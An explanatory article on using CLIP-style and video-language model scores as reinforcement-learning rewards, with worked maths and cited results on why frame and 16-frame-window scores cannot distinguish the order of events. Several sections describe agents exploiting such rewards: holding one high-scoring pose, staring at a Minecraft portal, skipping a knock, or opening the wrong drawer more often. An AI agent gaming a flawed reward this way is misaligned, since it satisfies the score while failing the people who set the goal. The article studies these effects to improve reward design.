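# Image rewards and video-language rewards for goals defined by the order of events

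## How a picture or a video becomes a reward

Vision-language rewards are scores that a pretrained model computes from camera images and a written description, and that a robot or software agent learns to raise. They are useful because a formula that recognises a kneeling robot or a tidy kitchen is hard to write, and paying people to grade thousands of attempts is expensive, whereas a model that already relates pictures to words can grade every attempt from a single sentence. Much of the early work dealt with goals that one can check in a photograph of the end result. Many instructions, such as "Put the fork in the sink, then turn on the water", also specify the order of events, and a photograph taken afterwards may look the same whichever came first. Whether a reward can teach such a goal depends on which images go into the score and on what visible traces the earlier events leave.

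### Reward, return and discounting

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step the agent chooses an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward. Animal trainers have taught with rewards for thousands of years (ACM, 2025).

Take a household robot that clears dirty cups from a table. It earns 1 for each cup it puts in the dishwasher and 0 at every other step. One attempt from start to finish is an episode, and the sum of the rewards over an episode is the return, so two cups make a return of 2. Designers usually discount later rewards, which means that they multiply the reward at step t by γᵗ, where γ is a number a little below 1:

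G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a robot that delivers its cups at steps 5 and 10 has a return of 0.59 + 0.35 = 0.94. A slower robot that delivers the same two cups at steps 10 and 20 has a return of only 0.47. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and training adjusts the policy only to raise the average return. If the owner also wants the cups rinsed first but no reward depends on rinsing, training does not favour a robot that rinses.

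### From a sentence and an image to a number

A model that compares pictures with text first turns both into lists of numbers of equal length. Such a list is an embedding, and one can think of it as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two arrows point the same way. To compute it, multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both arrows:

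cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine similarity between two embeddings lies between −1 and 1. Suppose that embeddings have only two dimensions, and that a sentence has the embedding (3, 4), one image has (4, 3) and another has (4, −3). All three embeddings have length 5, so the first image scores (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96 against the sentence and the second scores (12 − 12)/25 = 0.

The comparison is useful only if pictures and their descriptions have similar embeddings, which requires training. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and they trained it on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. Each step of contrastive training takes a batch of N image-text pairs and computes the similarity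 of every image with every text. It then adjusts both encoders so that the N true pairs score higher and the N² − N mismatched pairs, called negatives, score lower. With their batch size of 32,768, a single step involves more than a billion negatives.

The choice of negatives affects what the encoders learn to distinguish. In a batch of random web captions, the wrong captions for a picture of a fork are mostly about other things, such as dogs or cars, so recognising objects is enough to reject them. A caption with the same objects but the events in reverse order will hardly ever turn up, so training does little to teach the encoders to tell one order from the other.

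Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used CLIP's similarity directly as a reward:

R(s) = cos(CLIP_text(prompt), CLIP_image(ψ(s)))

In this formula, s is the state of the simulated world, ψ(s) is the camera image of that state, and the prompt is a phrase such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". "Zero-shot" means that CLIP needs no extra training for the task. The system stores images as the agent acts in the simulator. At regular intervals it runs a batch of them through the image encoder and compares each resulting embedding with that of the prompt, which it computes only once. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then uses these similarities in place of a hand-written reward. The policy shifts towards actions that led to high scores, the new policy produces new images, and the cycle repeats.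 Rocamonde and colleagues used this method to train a simulated humanoid to hold several poses.

In *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a survey of the field, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution that raw scores from pretrained models often need normalising or thresholding before an agent can learn from them. A similarity of 0.3, for example, does not mean that the task is 30 percent done. The survey also describes a newer way to obtain a score, using a model that can answer questions about pictures. Developers commonly build such a model by joining a large language model to an image encoder such as *SigLIP 2* (2025), a successor to CLIP. A reward designer can ask the model whether the task is complete and use the probability it assigns to the word "true" as the score. Other recent systems fine-tune such a model to output a progress score or a grade.

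### What goes into the score

A reward cannot depend on images that the model never receives, however the reward is computed. Zhang and colleagues sort reward models by their input, and four inputs matter for goals that involve order. In what follows, x₁, x₂, …, x_T are the frames of an episode, each a single image.

The simplest reward scores one frame against the text, r_t = f(x_t, text). It is fast and gives the agent a score at every step. But according to the survey, states that look alike can mean different things depending on what happened before.

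A sliding-window reward uses the last k frames and the text, r_t = f(x_{t−k+1}, …, x_t, text). A short run of frames, or clip, can show motion, such as whether a door is opening or closing. But at ten frames a second, a window of 20 frames covers only two seconds. If the robot drops the fork into the sink and reaches the tap five seconds later, no window contains both events.

A reward computed on the whole episode, R = f(x₁, …, x_T, text), covers every event, but the agent receives only a single number at the end, which does not identify which actions led to it. Some models instead take all the frames up to the present, so they can score an attempt while it is still running. Long inputs are slow to process, so many models sample frames sparsely and can miss a quick event that happens between two samples.

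The last option compares the episode with a demonstration, a recording d₁, …, d_M of someone doing the task properly: R = sim(x₁…x_T, d₁…d_M). The recording specifies the intended procedure and physical details that are hard to describe in words. But someone has to make the recording, and according to Zhang and colleagues, the comparison can work less well when the camera angle, robot's body or room layout differs from that in the recording.

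A longer input allows a score to depend on order but doesn't guarantee that it will. If a model averages the embeddings of all the frames, the average is the same in any order. Summing the scores of single frames has much the same effect.

### Kinds of goal

| Class of goal | Household example | What decides success |
|---|---|---|
| Final state | "Have the table set for two." | How things look at the end |
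| Order | "Put the fork in the sink, then turn on the water." | The sequence of the named events |
| Process | "Stir the sauce slowly." | The manner of doing it |
| Repetition or count | "Ring the doorbell twice." | How many times it happens |
| "Never do X on the way" | "Bring the kettle to the table, and never carry it over the sleeping cat." | Whether X happens at any moment |

Rocamonde and colleagues tested only final-state goals and suggested that encoding videos could extend the method. *ViSTa Dataset* (Wybitul, Gunter and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes outcome-based supervision, which checks only whether the agent reached a particular result, from process-based supervision, which examines how it acted along the way. All the rows below the first can require process-based supervision.

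Real instructions often combine several classes. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) describes a care robot that should make sure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours. This instruction combines a count, a schedule and a prohibition on a second pill. The same robot might have to visit the rooms of a ward in a given order. In *HeLM* (2026), a recent set of robot tasks, a robot presses a button a certain number of times and is then given a new total to reach. If it has pressed twice and must reach five, it needs three more presses, which it can work out only if it has kept count. In another task, a person presses three coloured buttons and the robot has to repeat the order.

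### Rewards that depend on history

An ordinary, or Markovian, reward is a function of the present state, R(s_t), whereas a history-dependent, or non-Markovian, reward is a function of the whole sequence of states so far, R(s₀, s₁, …, s_t). The idea of history-dependent rewards is older than any of the models above. In *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove observed that people often want to reward behaviour that extends over time, but the standard mathematics allowed rewards for single states only.

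A general remedy is to add memory to the state. Thiébaux and colleagues give the case of a robot that should earn a reward only the first time it achieves something. One extra bit, which records whether the achievement has already happened, is enough. The fork task also needs one bit, which starts at 0 and changes to 1 if the fork lands in the sink while the tap is off. The agent earns its reward if the tap opens while the bit is 1. The present state and the bit together determine the reward, so the rest of the history can be discarded.

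Some rows of the table need less than this. A penalty for each frame in which the kettle is above the cat requires no memory, provided the camera has both in view. Judging slow stirring requires a few consecutive frames, because a still image does not show speed. Order and count are harder, because the relevant events can be arbitrarily far apart.

### Visible traces

Some events leave a visible trace, which is something in the present image that shows what happened earlier. Pouring leaves a full cup, so a single picture taken afterwards is good evidence that somebody poured. In "knock, then enter", the knock leaves no visible trace, so an image of the robot in the room looks the same whether or not it knocked.

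The fork is a less obvious case. The episode ends with a wet fork under a running tap whether the fork goes into the sink before or after the water comes on. The wetness shows that the fork met the water, but not which came first. The frames in between do differ, since a fork in a sink with the tap off appears only in the right order, when the fork goes in first. A reward on single frames could in principle be higher for that scene, but it would depend on that frame alone, with no record of what came before or after it.

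Wybitul and colleagues show two videos made of the same three actions in different orders. In one, a person puts a fork in the sink, turns on the water and picks the fork up again. In the other, a person picks the fork up from the sink, puts it back and turns on the water. The first video should end with the fork in the person's hand and the second with the fork in the sink, so the last frame is enough to tell the two orders apart.

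Two button tasks in *Masked Generative Policy for Robotic Control* (2025) show how an event can leave no visible trace or an ambiguous one. In the first, a robot must press four lit buttons in the order red, green, blue, yellow. A button's light goes out while the robot holds it down and comes back on when the robot releases it, so the scene looks the same after a correct press as it did before. In the second, each press changes the button to its next colour. This leaves a visible change, but identical frames can still belong to different stages of the task, because a blue button may have started blue or changed from green.

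### When two behaviours score the same

If a reward gives two behaviours the same score, something other than the stated goal decides which one the agent learns. Often that is speed. Suppose the robot earns 1 and the episode ends when an image shows it inside the room, and knocking takes three steps. With γ = 0.9, walking straight in at step 5 gives a return of 0.59, while knocking first and entering at step 8 gives 0.43. Both final images earn the same reward, but discounting favours the earlier entry, so the robot learns not to knock.

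Where speed makes no difference, the agent's starting habits can decide. Training often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and the best policy under such a penalty has a known form. For two behaviours A and B with returns R_A and R_B, starting probabilities p₀ and a penalty of strength β,

p(A)/p(B) = p₀(A)/p₀(B) × exp((R_A − R_B)/β)

When the returns are equal, the last factor is 1, and the ratio of A to B is the same as before training. Both can still become more frequent as lower-scoring behaviours become less frequent.

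In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in a robot arm that had to open the middle one of several drawers. Their reward model, Robometer, separated successes from failures well overall, but when it compared an attempt that opened the right drawer with one that opened the wrong drawer, it scored the right one higher only about 54 percent of the time, where chance is 50. Training on its scores raised the success rate from 17.2 to 27.4 percent, but it also raised wrong-drawer failures from 14.1 to 25.0 percent of attempts. When the same training used the simulator's own record of task completion, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures did not change measurably. On a physical robot, training with Robometer raised wrong-drawer failures from 8.3 to 24.2 percent of trials.

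That experiment involved confusion between objects. But the formula contains only scores and starting probabilities, so a reward that cannot distinguish the right order from the wrong one should have the same effect, and both orders would become more common. A designer who tracked only the success rate would see it rise and miss the increase in the wrong order.

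## CLIP scoring single frames: poses of a simulated humanoid

In 2023 Rocamonde and colleagues trained a humanoid robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo with no reward except the CLIP similarity between the current frame and the prompt.

### Eight poses

CLIP scored the robot's steps in batches of 3,200, and a standard algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, used the scores to update the policy. Each run lasted 10 million steps, divided into episodes of 100 steps.

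The discount factor was 0.95, so the weights on the 100 rewards of an episode add up to about 20. If kneeling raises the similarity by 0.05, a robot that kneels at once and stays down increases its return by about 1. How it gets to its knees affects the return only through the rewards for the frames on the way and the time it takes.

Rocamonde and colleagues wrote one prompt for each task and kept the first wording they tried.

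| Prompt | What the rater looked for | Success |
|---|---|---|
| "a humanoid robot kneeling" | Both knees on the floor, in balance | 100% |
| "a humanoid robot seated down, meditating in the lotus position" | Seated, knees out, feet in | 100% |
| "a humanoid robot standing up" | Standing without falling | 100% |
| "a humanoid robot standing up, with both arms raised" | Standing, both arms up | 100% |
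| "a humanoid robot practicing gymnastics, doing the side splits" | Legs stretched out on the floor | 100% |
| "a humanoid robot standing up with hands on hips" | Hands at the base of the hips | 64% |
| "a humanoid robot standing up on one leg" | One foot on the floor, in balance | 0% |
| "a humanoid robot standing up, with its arms crossed" | Arms crossed, not just touching | 0% |

These figures come from the saved policy with the highest CLIP reward from four runs of each task. One author watched 100 episodes and counted an episode as a success if the robot was in the pose for at least 50 of the 100 steps.

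All eight are poses to hold. Two of the prompts mention activities, meditating and practising gymnastics, but the rater checked only the position of the body. The success rule also does not depend on order. A robot that knelt for half of an episode would pass whether it fell over before or after kneeling.

Standing on one leg may have failed because the simulated robot's round feet make balancing that way impossible. Crossed arms and hands on hips look much like ordinary standing, and Rocamonde and colleagues suspected that CLIP could not distinguish these poses. Kneeling succeeded in 36 percent of episodes with the simulator's original colours and camera, 91 percent with more realistic textures, and 100 percent when the camera angle was also improved. Only the largest public CLIP model of the time produced any successful kneeling, and the three smaller ones tested scored 0 percent.

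They kept to goals of this kind because an image encoder handles them most easily, and left the rest to future video encoders.

### A process learned from its end

One of the simpler experiments did produce a sequence of movements, although the prompt described only the final state. In MountainCar, a standard test problem, a car sits in a valley with an engine too weak to drive straight up the hill, so it has to back up the opposite slope and rock back and forth until it has enough speed. The prompt was "a car at the peak of the mountain, next to the yellow flag".

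Rocamonde and colleagues adjusted the reward here with a second, neutral prompt, "a car in the mountain". Write s, g and b for the embeddings of the image, the goal prompt and the neutral prompt, each scaled to length 1, and L for the line through g and b. The adjusted reward is

R = 1 − ½‖α·proj_L(s) + (1 − α)·s − g‖²

At α = 0 the formula gives the cosine similarity, because ‖s − g‖² = 2 − 2(s · g) for vectors of length 1. As α grows, it discards more of the image content unrelated to the difference between the two prompts, such as the colour of the sky.

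With realistic textures on the mountain and the car, the trained car reached the peak every time for most values of α, but training failed with the simulator's plain drawing. The original problem ends the episode when the car arrives, a rule that was removed because it would have leaked information about success. The discount was set at 0.9999, so a reward 200 steps away kept 98 percent of its value and the car lost little by taking the long detour.

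The car learned to rock back and forth because it had no other way up the hill. With a stronger engine, it would have driven straight to the flag and earned more reward by arriving sooner. An end-state reward can teach a process when the physics rules out every shortcut, but it wouldn't teach an agent to knock before entering, because the door opens just as well without a knock.

The same reasoning applies to many household chores. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) trained agents in a simulated home on tasks that included picking up an object and placing it near another. The agent must grasp the object before it can put it down, so a reward for the final image is enough to teach both steps in order. To compute the reward, they compared the image with the goal description and with descriptions of other tasks, then turned the similarities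 into probabilities. If the probability of the goal passed a threshold, the agent received a reward of 1 and the episode ended.

Baumli and colleagues also trained agents to open apps on a simulated Android phone. Prompts of the form "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android" produced better agents than "Open [TASK]". They suggested that CLIP's training captions make a description of the finished state more useful than an action verb.

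### Reordering the frames

Where physics leaves several orders open, the arithmetic of the return becomes decisive. Let f(x) be the score of frame x against a fixed caption. Without discounting, the return of an episode is

G = f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(x_T)

A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so any rearrangement of the same frames has the same return. This holds for every f, including one from a much better model than CLIP.

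Suppose a caption describes event A followed by event B. Frames showing A score 0.30, frames showing B score 0.28, and neutral frames, N, score 0.20.

| Episode | Total | Total with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| N A N B N | 1.18 | 0.9673 |
| N B N A N | 1.18 | 0.9639 |
| A A A A A | 1.50 | 1.2285 |

Discounting breaks the tie, but not in a useful way. If the two events happen at steps i and j, with i earlier, and score a and b, putting A first instead of B changes the return by

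(a − b)(γⁱ − γʲ)

Here that is 0.02 × (0.9 − 0.729), or about 0.0034. The second factor is always positive, so the return is higher when the event with the higher score comes first. In this example that happens to be the order in the caption. If B had scored 0.30 and A 0.28, the wrong order would have had the higher return by the same amount. Rewording the caption may change the scores, but which order gets the higher return still depends on which score is larger.

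The last row is a bigger problem because holding A for the whole episode earns more than either sequence, with or without discounting. Even if the robot has to start from a neutral frame, N A A A A totals 1.40. An agent that maximises this reward therefore performs neither sequence if it can stay in A or return to it often. That behaviour is right for a robot told to kneel, but not for one told to kneel and then stand up.

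Giving the reward once and then ending the episode, as Baumli and colleagues did, removes the agent's reason to hold a pose. But if a frame of A is enough to pass the threshold, the episode ends before the agent does B. If only a frame of B passes, the agent has no reason to do A first.

Averages have the same limitation. A film of someone sitting down has the same average when played backwards, though it then shows someone standing up. Researchers use averages for evaluation as well as training. *Re²MoGen* (2026), a system that generates human movements from text, reports the average CLIP similarity between the description and each frame, alongside a vision-language model's score for the full video. Wybitul and colleagues also averaged CLIP's outputs across frames when they tested how well it could evaluate videos.

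The offline test that Rocamonde and colleagues used to compare reward models also does not depend on the order of the images. They pooled images from many episodes, and a person labelled each one as showing the goal or not. They then computed a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between these labels and CLIP's scores. The distance is 0 for perfect agreement and about 0.71 for no correlation, and shuffling the images does not change it. The test is sensible for a pose such as kneeling, but a reward model could score perfectly on it and still be useless for a goal defined by the order of events.

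### When a frame carries its own history

The argument assumes that both orders consist of the same frames, which can be false when the order of events leaves visible traces. If a robot puts socks and then shoes on a doll, the last frame shows shoes. In the reverse order, it shows socks stretched over shoes. A model that recognises the difference can reward the right order from the last frame, much as it rewards a pose.

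The scene may also contain an explicit record of past events, such as a checklist on the wall that the robot ticks after each step or a counter on a screen. The current image then includes information about what happened earlier. A designer can also keep such a record in software, for example with an automaton that stores which steps are complete.

A simulator may keep track of whether the robot has knocked, but CLIP receives only the camera image, so the reward can't use that record unless the image shows it.

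### What no reward on single states can express

Might a better reward, with access to the whole state and to the agent's actions, avoid the problem? Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that it cannot always do so. They considered environments with a finite number of states and Markov rewards, which in their definition may also take the action and the next state into account. A designer could specify a task as

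- a set of acceptable policies, all of which should be optimal while every other policy does worse,
- a ranking of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked, or
- a ranking of trajectories, meaning sequences of states and actions, again with some pairs left unranked.

For each kind of task, their theorem states that there are environments and tasks that no such reward captures.

In their simplest example, a robot on a grid can move left, right, up or down, but should choose the same direction in every square. The state is the robot's position. No Markov reward makes the four policies that do this better than all others, because whether "left" is acceptable in one square depends on what the policy does in the other squares.

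The proof itself uses a smaller case with two states and two actions, which one can picture as a cleaning job. A robot cleans the kitchen and then the hall. It has a mop and a duster and should use each exactly once, in either order. Let K_m and K_d be the rewards for mopping and dusting the kitchen, and H_m and H_d those for the hall. The two acceptable episodes have the returns

K_m + γH_d and K_d + γH_m

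and the two unacceptable ones have

K_m + γH_m and K_d + γH_d

The returns of the two acceptable episodes add up to K_m + K_d + γ(H_m + H_d), and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable episodes had higher returns than both unacceptable ones, their sum would be higher too, so this is impossible for any value of γ.

As in the fork task, one bit of memory is enough. If the state in the hall includes which tool the robot used in the kitchen, the designer can reward the robot for using the other one. Abel and colleagues chose to take the states as given and leave history-based rewards aside, partly because it was unclear whether allowing them would also require changing the state space. A later paper, *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), also stresses that the limits apply to rewards that are Markov in the environment's own state space. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional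 Markov Reward* (2023) instead uses several reward signals and shows that together they can always characterise a set of deterministic policies.

Rewards can still express some ordered goals despite the theorem, because a state often contains enough history. Abel and colleagues gave an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward if one exists and reports when none does. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some of the sets could not be expressed by any reward, so the problem also arises outside contrived cases.

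CLIP's frame reward is more restricted than the rewards in the theorem. A designer with access to actions could at least reward the robot for knocking outside the door, but a frame score can do so only if the knock is visible in a still image.

### Teaching movements with frame scores

Running and jumping are a useful test because they consist of different poses in a particular order. A photograph of a runner usually shows one leg forward and the other back, and a reward based on single frames gives a high score to that pose whether or not the legs ever alternate.

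In *MVR*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on nine tasks for a simulated humanoid. They compared an ordinary task reward, such as one for forward speed, with the same reward plus a CLIP frame score. Their own method, MVR, adds guidance from video instead of the CLIP score. The table gives average returns over three runs, out of a maximum of 1,000.

| Task | Task reward only | With CLIP frame score | MVR |
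|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 511 | 535 | 927 |
| Run | 648 | 15 | 749 |
| Stairs | 283 | 45 | 209 |
| Slide | 515 | 163 | 735 |
| Stand | 577 | 729 | 919 |
| Sit, simple | 822 | 294 | 861 |
| Sit, hard | 512 | 323 | 757 |
| Balance, simple | 257 | 654 | 300 |
| Balance, hard | 92 | 107 | 96 |

Adding the frame score almost eliminated running. Luo and colleagues explain that the agent keeps returning to the pose that best matches "running", like the agent that holds A in the example above. The frame score helped with standing and simple balancing, as expected for held poses.

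The results only partly fit the split between poses and movements, because the frame score hurt both sitting tasks and made little difference to walking. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to CLIP, because it used a model the same size as one that failed to teach kneeling in the 2023 experiments. A better-controlled test replaced the video scores in MVR with CLIP image scores, and performance also fell.

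MVR scores clips of 64 frames, filmed from one of four directions, with ViCLIP, a video-text encoder. Rendering and scoring every step would be slow, so it trains a small model f that assigns a value to each simulator state. For two state sequences s and s′, the predicted probability that s matches the description better is

P = σ(mean of f over s − mean of f over s′)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training fits these predictions to ViCLIP's comparisons of the corresponding videos.

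Averaging over states reintroduces the reordering problem. If s′ contains exactly the states of s in another order, the two means are equal and P is 0.5, whatever scores ViCLIP gave the two videos. MVR can still learn which states tend to occur in good running, and a simulator state can include information that a still image lacks, such as how fast a leg is moving. The task reward also keeps the robot moving forward, so the combination may be enough for a gait. But the learned reward would not capture the order in "touch the red block, then the blue one", even if the video encoder had recognised it.

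*AnySkill* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2024) keeps the frame score but learns movement separately. A low-level controller first learns short "atomic actions" by imitation, and a second policy then chooses among them to raise the CLIP similarity. Because each action is already a coherent movement, the humanoid does not have to learn from the reward how one pose follows another.

In *GROVE*, Cui, Liu and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to instructions such as "running while jumping hurdles" and "conduct the orchestra". They used a controller pretrained on human motion and had a language model write code for an additional reward function with constraints on joints and velocities. If CLIP's scores fall for eight steps in a row and end below a threshold, the language model writes a new function. They also trained a small network, Pose2CLIP, to predict CLIP's image embedding directly from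 joint positions. Its training data came from 1.7 million poses, rendered realistically from five angles.

Thirty people rated how well the resulting movements fulfilled the instructions, on a scale from 0 to 10. The average was 6.1 with ordinary CLIP scores alone, 6.8 with Pose2CLIP alone and 7.9 with Pose2CLIP and the generated code. Given the hurdles instruction, the robot trained with ordinary CLIP scores ran but barely left the ground, while the one trained with Pose2CLIP jumped. Scoring single frames can therefore train a robot to jump if frames of it in mid-air score highly, since it can only get there by taking off and will then have to land. As with the rocking car, the order of events comes from physics, with help here from the pretrained controller.

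Another option is to train the encoder on how an action progresses. *Provable Ordering and Continuity in Vision-Language Pretraining for Generalizable Embodied Agents* (2025) still computes the reward as the cosine similarity between one frame and the instruction. On a kitchen video, the score for "open cupboard" rises until the cupboard is open and falls as the next actions begin. This score is a good signal for a single action whose progress is visible in the door's position. Adding up such scores over several actions would still lose the order of the actions.

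A still image shows neither speed nor acceleration, so a frame score cannot judge smoothness, and even clips may not be enough. In *PhySA*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) had four commercial vision-language models rate the gait in short clips of a walking humanoid. The models tended to give jerkier movement higher scores, with an average correlation of 0.66 between joint acceleration and score. The researchers therefore computed smoothness from the simulator's record of the joints and penalised jerky movement directly. The penalty module on its own reduced joint acceleration by about 30 percent, whereas removing the visual score from the full system had no measurable effect. The system updated the visual score only once every 200,000 steps and added the same amount to every step in between, so the score could not reward any particular way of walking.

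## MineCLIP: scoring the last 16 frames in Minecraft

An encoder that takes several frames at once can, in principle, distinguish a film of someone sitting down from the same film played backwards. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *MINEDOJO*, trained such an encoder, MineCLIP, on Minecraft videos and used its scores to reward agents that play the game. Minecraft has no fixed storyline and no score to maximise. Players roam a world made of blocks, keep animals, fight monsters and build what they like, and many post narrated recordings on YouTube.

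### From narrated videos to a reward

Fan and colleagues collected more than 730,000 narrated videos, totalling 33 years. They searched the transcripts for the names of Minecraft creatures, blocks and items, and lengthened each matching passage to between 16 and 77 tokens (words or pieces of words). They then centred a video clip of 8 to 16 seconds on a random moment within the passage. This produced 640,000 pairs of clip and text.

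MineCLIP scores a clip against a sentence in four steps:

1. A frame encoder, which starts as a copy of CLIP's image encoder, turns each of 16 frames into an embedding of 512 numbers.
2. A temporal aggregator combines the 16 embeddings into one.
3. Two small adapter layers adjust the combined embedding.
4. CLIP's text encoder embeds the sentence, and the model compares the two embeddings.

MineCLIP is trained contrastively, with transcripts of other clips as negatives, so its training teaches as little about the order of events as CLIP's does. Training updates only the last two layers of each CLIP encoder and the parts MineCLIP adds.

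At each step of play, the system scores a window of the agent's latest 16 frames. Consecutive windows share 15 frames, so the system stores the frame embeddings and encodes only the new frame.

For the goal "shear a sheep", MineCLIP compares the window with that phrase and with negative prompts such as "milk a cow" and "hunt a sheep", then converts the similarities into probabilities. If P is the probability of the goal and N the number of prompts, the reward that Fan and colleagues call DIRECT is

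r = max(P − 1/N, 0)

The reward is the amount by which the goal prompt's probability exceeds 1/N, the probability that random guessing would give each of N prompts. With four prompts, a probability of 0.40 gives a reward of 0.15, and a probability of 0.25 or less gives zero. For a goal with ordered events, a designer could add the reverse order as a negative prompt, but this would help only if the encoder scored the two orders differently.

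### Averaging or attention

Fan and colleagues built two versions of the temporal aggregator. MineCLIP[avg] averages the 16 frame embeddings, so, as they point out, the order of the frames doesn't affect the score. MineCLIP[attn] passes the embeddings through two transformer layers, which can take their order into account. It can therefore score a clip of an agent walking up to a cow higher than the same clip played backwards.

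They trained one agent for each of three groups of four tasks. The table shows the percentage of successful episodes, averaged over three training runs with 200 test episodes each, and the spread between runs.

| Task | Attention | Averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Milk Cow | 64.5 ± 37.1 | 6.5 ± 3.5 |
| Hunt Cow | 83.5 ± 7.1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Shear Sheep | 12.1 ± 9.1 | 0.6 ± 0.2 |
| Hunt Sheep | 8.1 ± 4.1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
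| Combat Spider | 80.5 ± 13.0 | 60.1 ± 42.5 |
| Combat Zombie | 47.3 ± 10.6 | 72.3 ± 6.4 |
| Combat Pigman | 1.6 ± 2.3 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Combat Enderman | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Find Nether Portal | 37.4 ± 40.8 | 89.8 ± 5.7 |
| Find Ocean | 33.4 ± 45.6 | 54.3 ± 40.7 |
| Dig Hole | 91.6 ± 5.9 | 88.1 ± 13.3 |
| Lay Carpet | 97.6 ± 1.9 | 98.8 ± 1.0 |

Attention does much better on the animal tasks, where the agent has to approach a moving target and use the right tool on it. Averaging does better against zombies and at finding the portal, a gateway to another region of the game. Some of the differences may be due to chance, since there were only three runs and their results sometimes varied by 40 points.

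In the animal and monster tasks, the agents also received a reward from the simulator for succeeding. The last four tasks are "creative" tasks, for which the simulator has no success test. In these tasks, MineCLIP was the only source of reward, and MineCLIP[attn] also classified episodes as successes or failures.

To check how reliably MineCLIP judges success, Fan and colleagues had people label 100 successful and 100 failed episodes of each of four creative tasks. They averaged MineCLIP's window scores over each episode and split the episodes into two groups at a threshold. The version of MineCLIP that combines the frames in a window with attention had F1 scores between 97.4 and 100, where 100 means perfect agreement with the human labels. The version that averages the frames scored between 98.4 and 100 and did at least as well on every task, so judging these tasks evidently does not require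 the order of frames within a window.

The appendix adds five more complex activities, with 50 YouTube segments each. Attention matched human judgments better than averaging on building a farm, a fence and a house, where it scored 63.7 against 37.4. Averaging was slightly ahead on riding a minecart and clearly ahead on building a swimming pool, at 94.7 against 85.0.

The use of order may not explain the results on cows, because attention also adds trainable layers, while averaging has no parameters. The extra layers could help by giving more weight to the most informative frames, whatever their order. A direct test would score each clip once as filmed and once with its frames shuffled. Shuffling could not change the averaging score, and any change in the attention score would have to come from order. Fan and colleagues report no such test in the main results or the appendix.

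None of the 12 tasks specifies an order either. *MINEDOJO* defines the automatic success test for 1,581 of its tasks as a function of the game's current state. An agent may need to do things in a certain order to succeed, such as making a tool before using it, but the test checks only the resulting state.

### How much time 16 frames cover

MineCLIP is trained on 16 frames spread evenly over 8 to 16 seconds of video, so neighbouring frames are half a second to a second apart. During play it scores 16 consecutive frames, one per agent step. Fan and colleagues do not give the length of a step in seconds, but Minecraft normally updates 20 times a second. If each step is one update, the 16 frames cover 0.8 seconds, a tenth of the length of the shortest training clips and a twentieth of the longest.

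Early in training, an agent swings its camera about in a way that human players do not. MineDojo reports that the reward was much less reliable on such jerky video, so its training method penalises abrupt changes in the agent's choice of actions over three consecutive steps.

*CLIP4MC* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up to MineCLIP, uses the same 16-frame window. Its training clips last 16 seconds, sampled at one frame per second. Its agents play episodes of 200 or 500 steps, so a 16-step window covers 8 percent of a 200-step episode and about 3 percent of a 500-step one.

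### When the window cannot hold both events

Consider the goal "milk the cow, then shear the sheep", and let g(w) be the score of a 16-frame window w, which may depend on the order of the frames in any way. For simplicity, suppose that milking (A) and shearing (B) take one frame each and that every other frame is the same neutral frame N. There are at least 15 neutral frames before the first event, between the two events, and after the second.

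The stretch from one event to the other is then at least 17 frames long, so no window contains both. As the window slides past A, there are 16 windows that contain it, one for each position that A can occupy, with neutral frames everywhere else. Call the sum of their scores S_A, and let S_B be the corresponding sum for B. An episode of T frames has T − 15 full windows, of which 32 contain an event, so the undiscounted return is

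G = S_A + S_B + (T − 47) · g(N, …, N)

Swapping the events leaves every term unchanged. The score therefore has the same problem with reordered windows that single-frame scores have with reordered frames. A better video encoder cannot solve this, because the formula holds for any g. The result is the same for events that last several frames, as long as each event is moved without being split up.

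If A and B are fewer than 16 steps apart, some windows contain both. At a distance of d steps, there are 16 − d such windows. Ten neutral frames between the events leave five windows whose scores could depend on the order, and 14 leave only one. Averaging ignores the order even within these windows, and the number of windows with only A or only B is the same for both orders, so the two orders score the same at any distance.

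Discounting breaks the tie in the same unhelpful way as with single frames, by favouring whichever order puts the more rewarding event first.

In the real game, the frames between events differ. After milking, the agent holds a full bucket, and a shorn sheep has visibly lost its wool. These differences can make one order score higher than the other, but they would be just as visible in a single frame. Fan and colleagues also suggest giving the reward model the steps of a written guide one at a time. The order would then come from outside the encoder.

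### Rewarding the change in score

On the portal task, using the raw probability P as the reward led to an agent that stared at the portal without moving closer or interacting with it. Like a humanoid that holds one high-scoring pose, it kept earning reward by staying where it was. Fan and colleagues therefore introduced the DELTA reward, which is the current probability minus the previous one:

r_t = P_t − P_{t−1}

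Added up over an episode without discounting, the intermediate values cancel:

(P₁ − P₀) + (P₂ − P₁) + … + (P_T − P_{T−1}) = P_T − P₀

The agent now earns a reward once for turning to face the portal and nothing for continuing to stare at it. But the total reward depends only on the first and last windows. An agent that milks the cow and then shears the sheep earns the same total as one that only shears the sheep, if their first and last windows are the same. DELTA therefore rewards an end state, or more exactly the last 16 frames.

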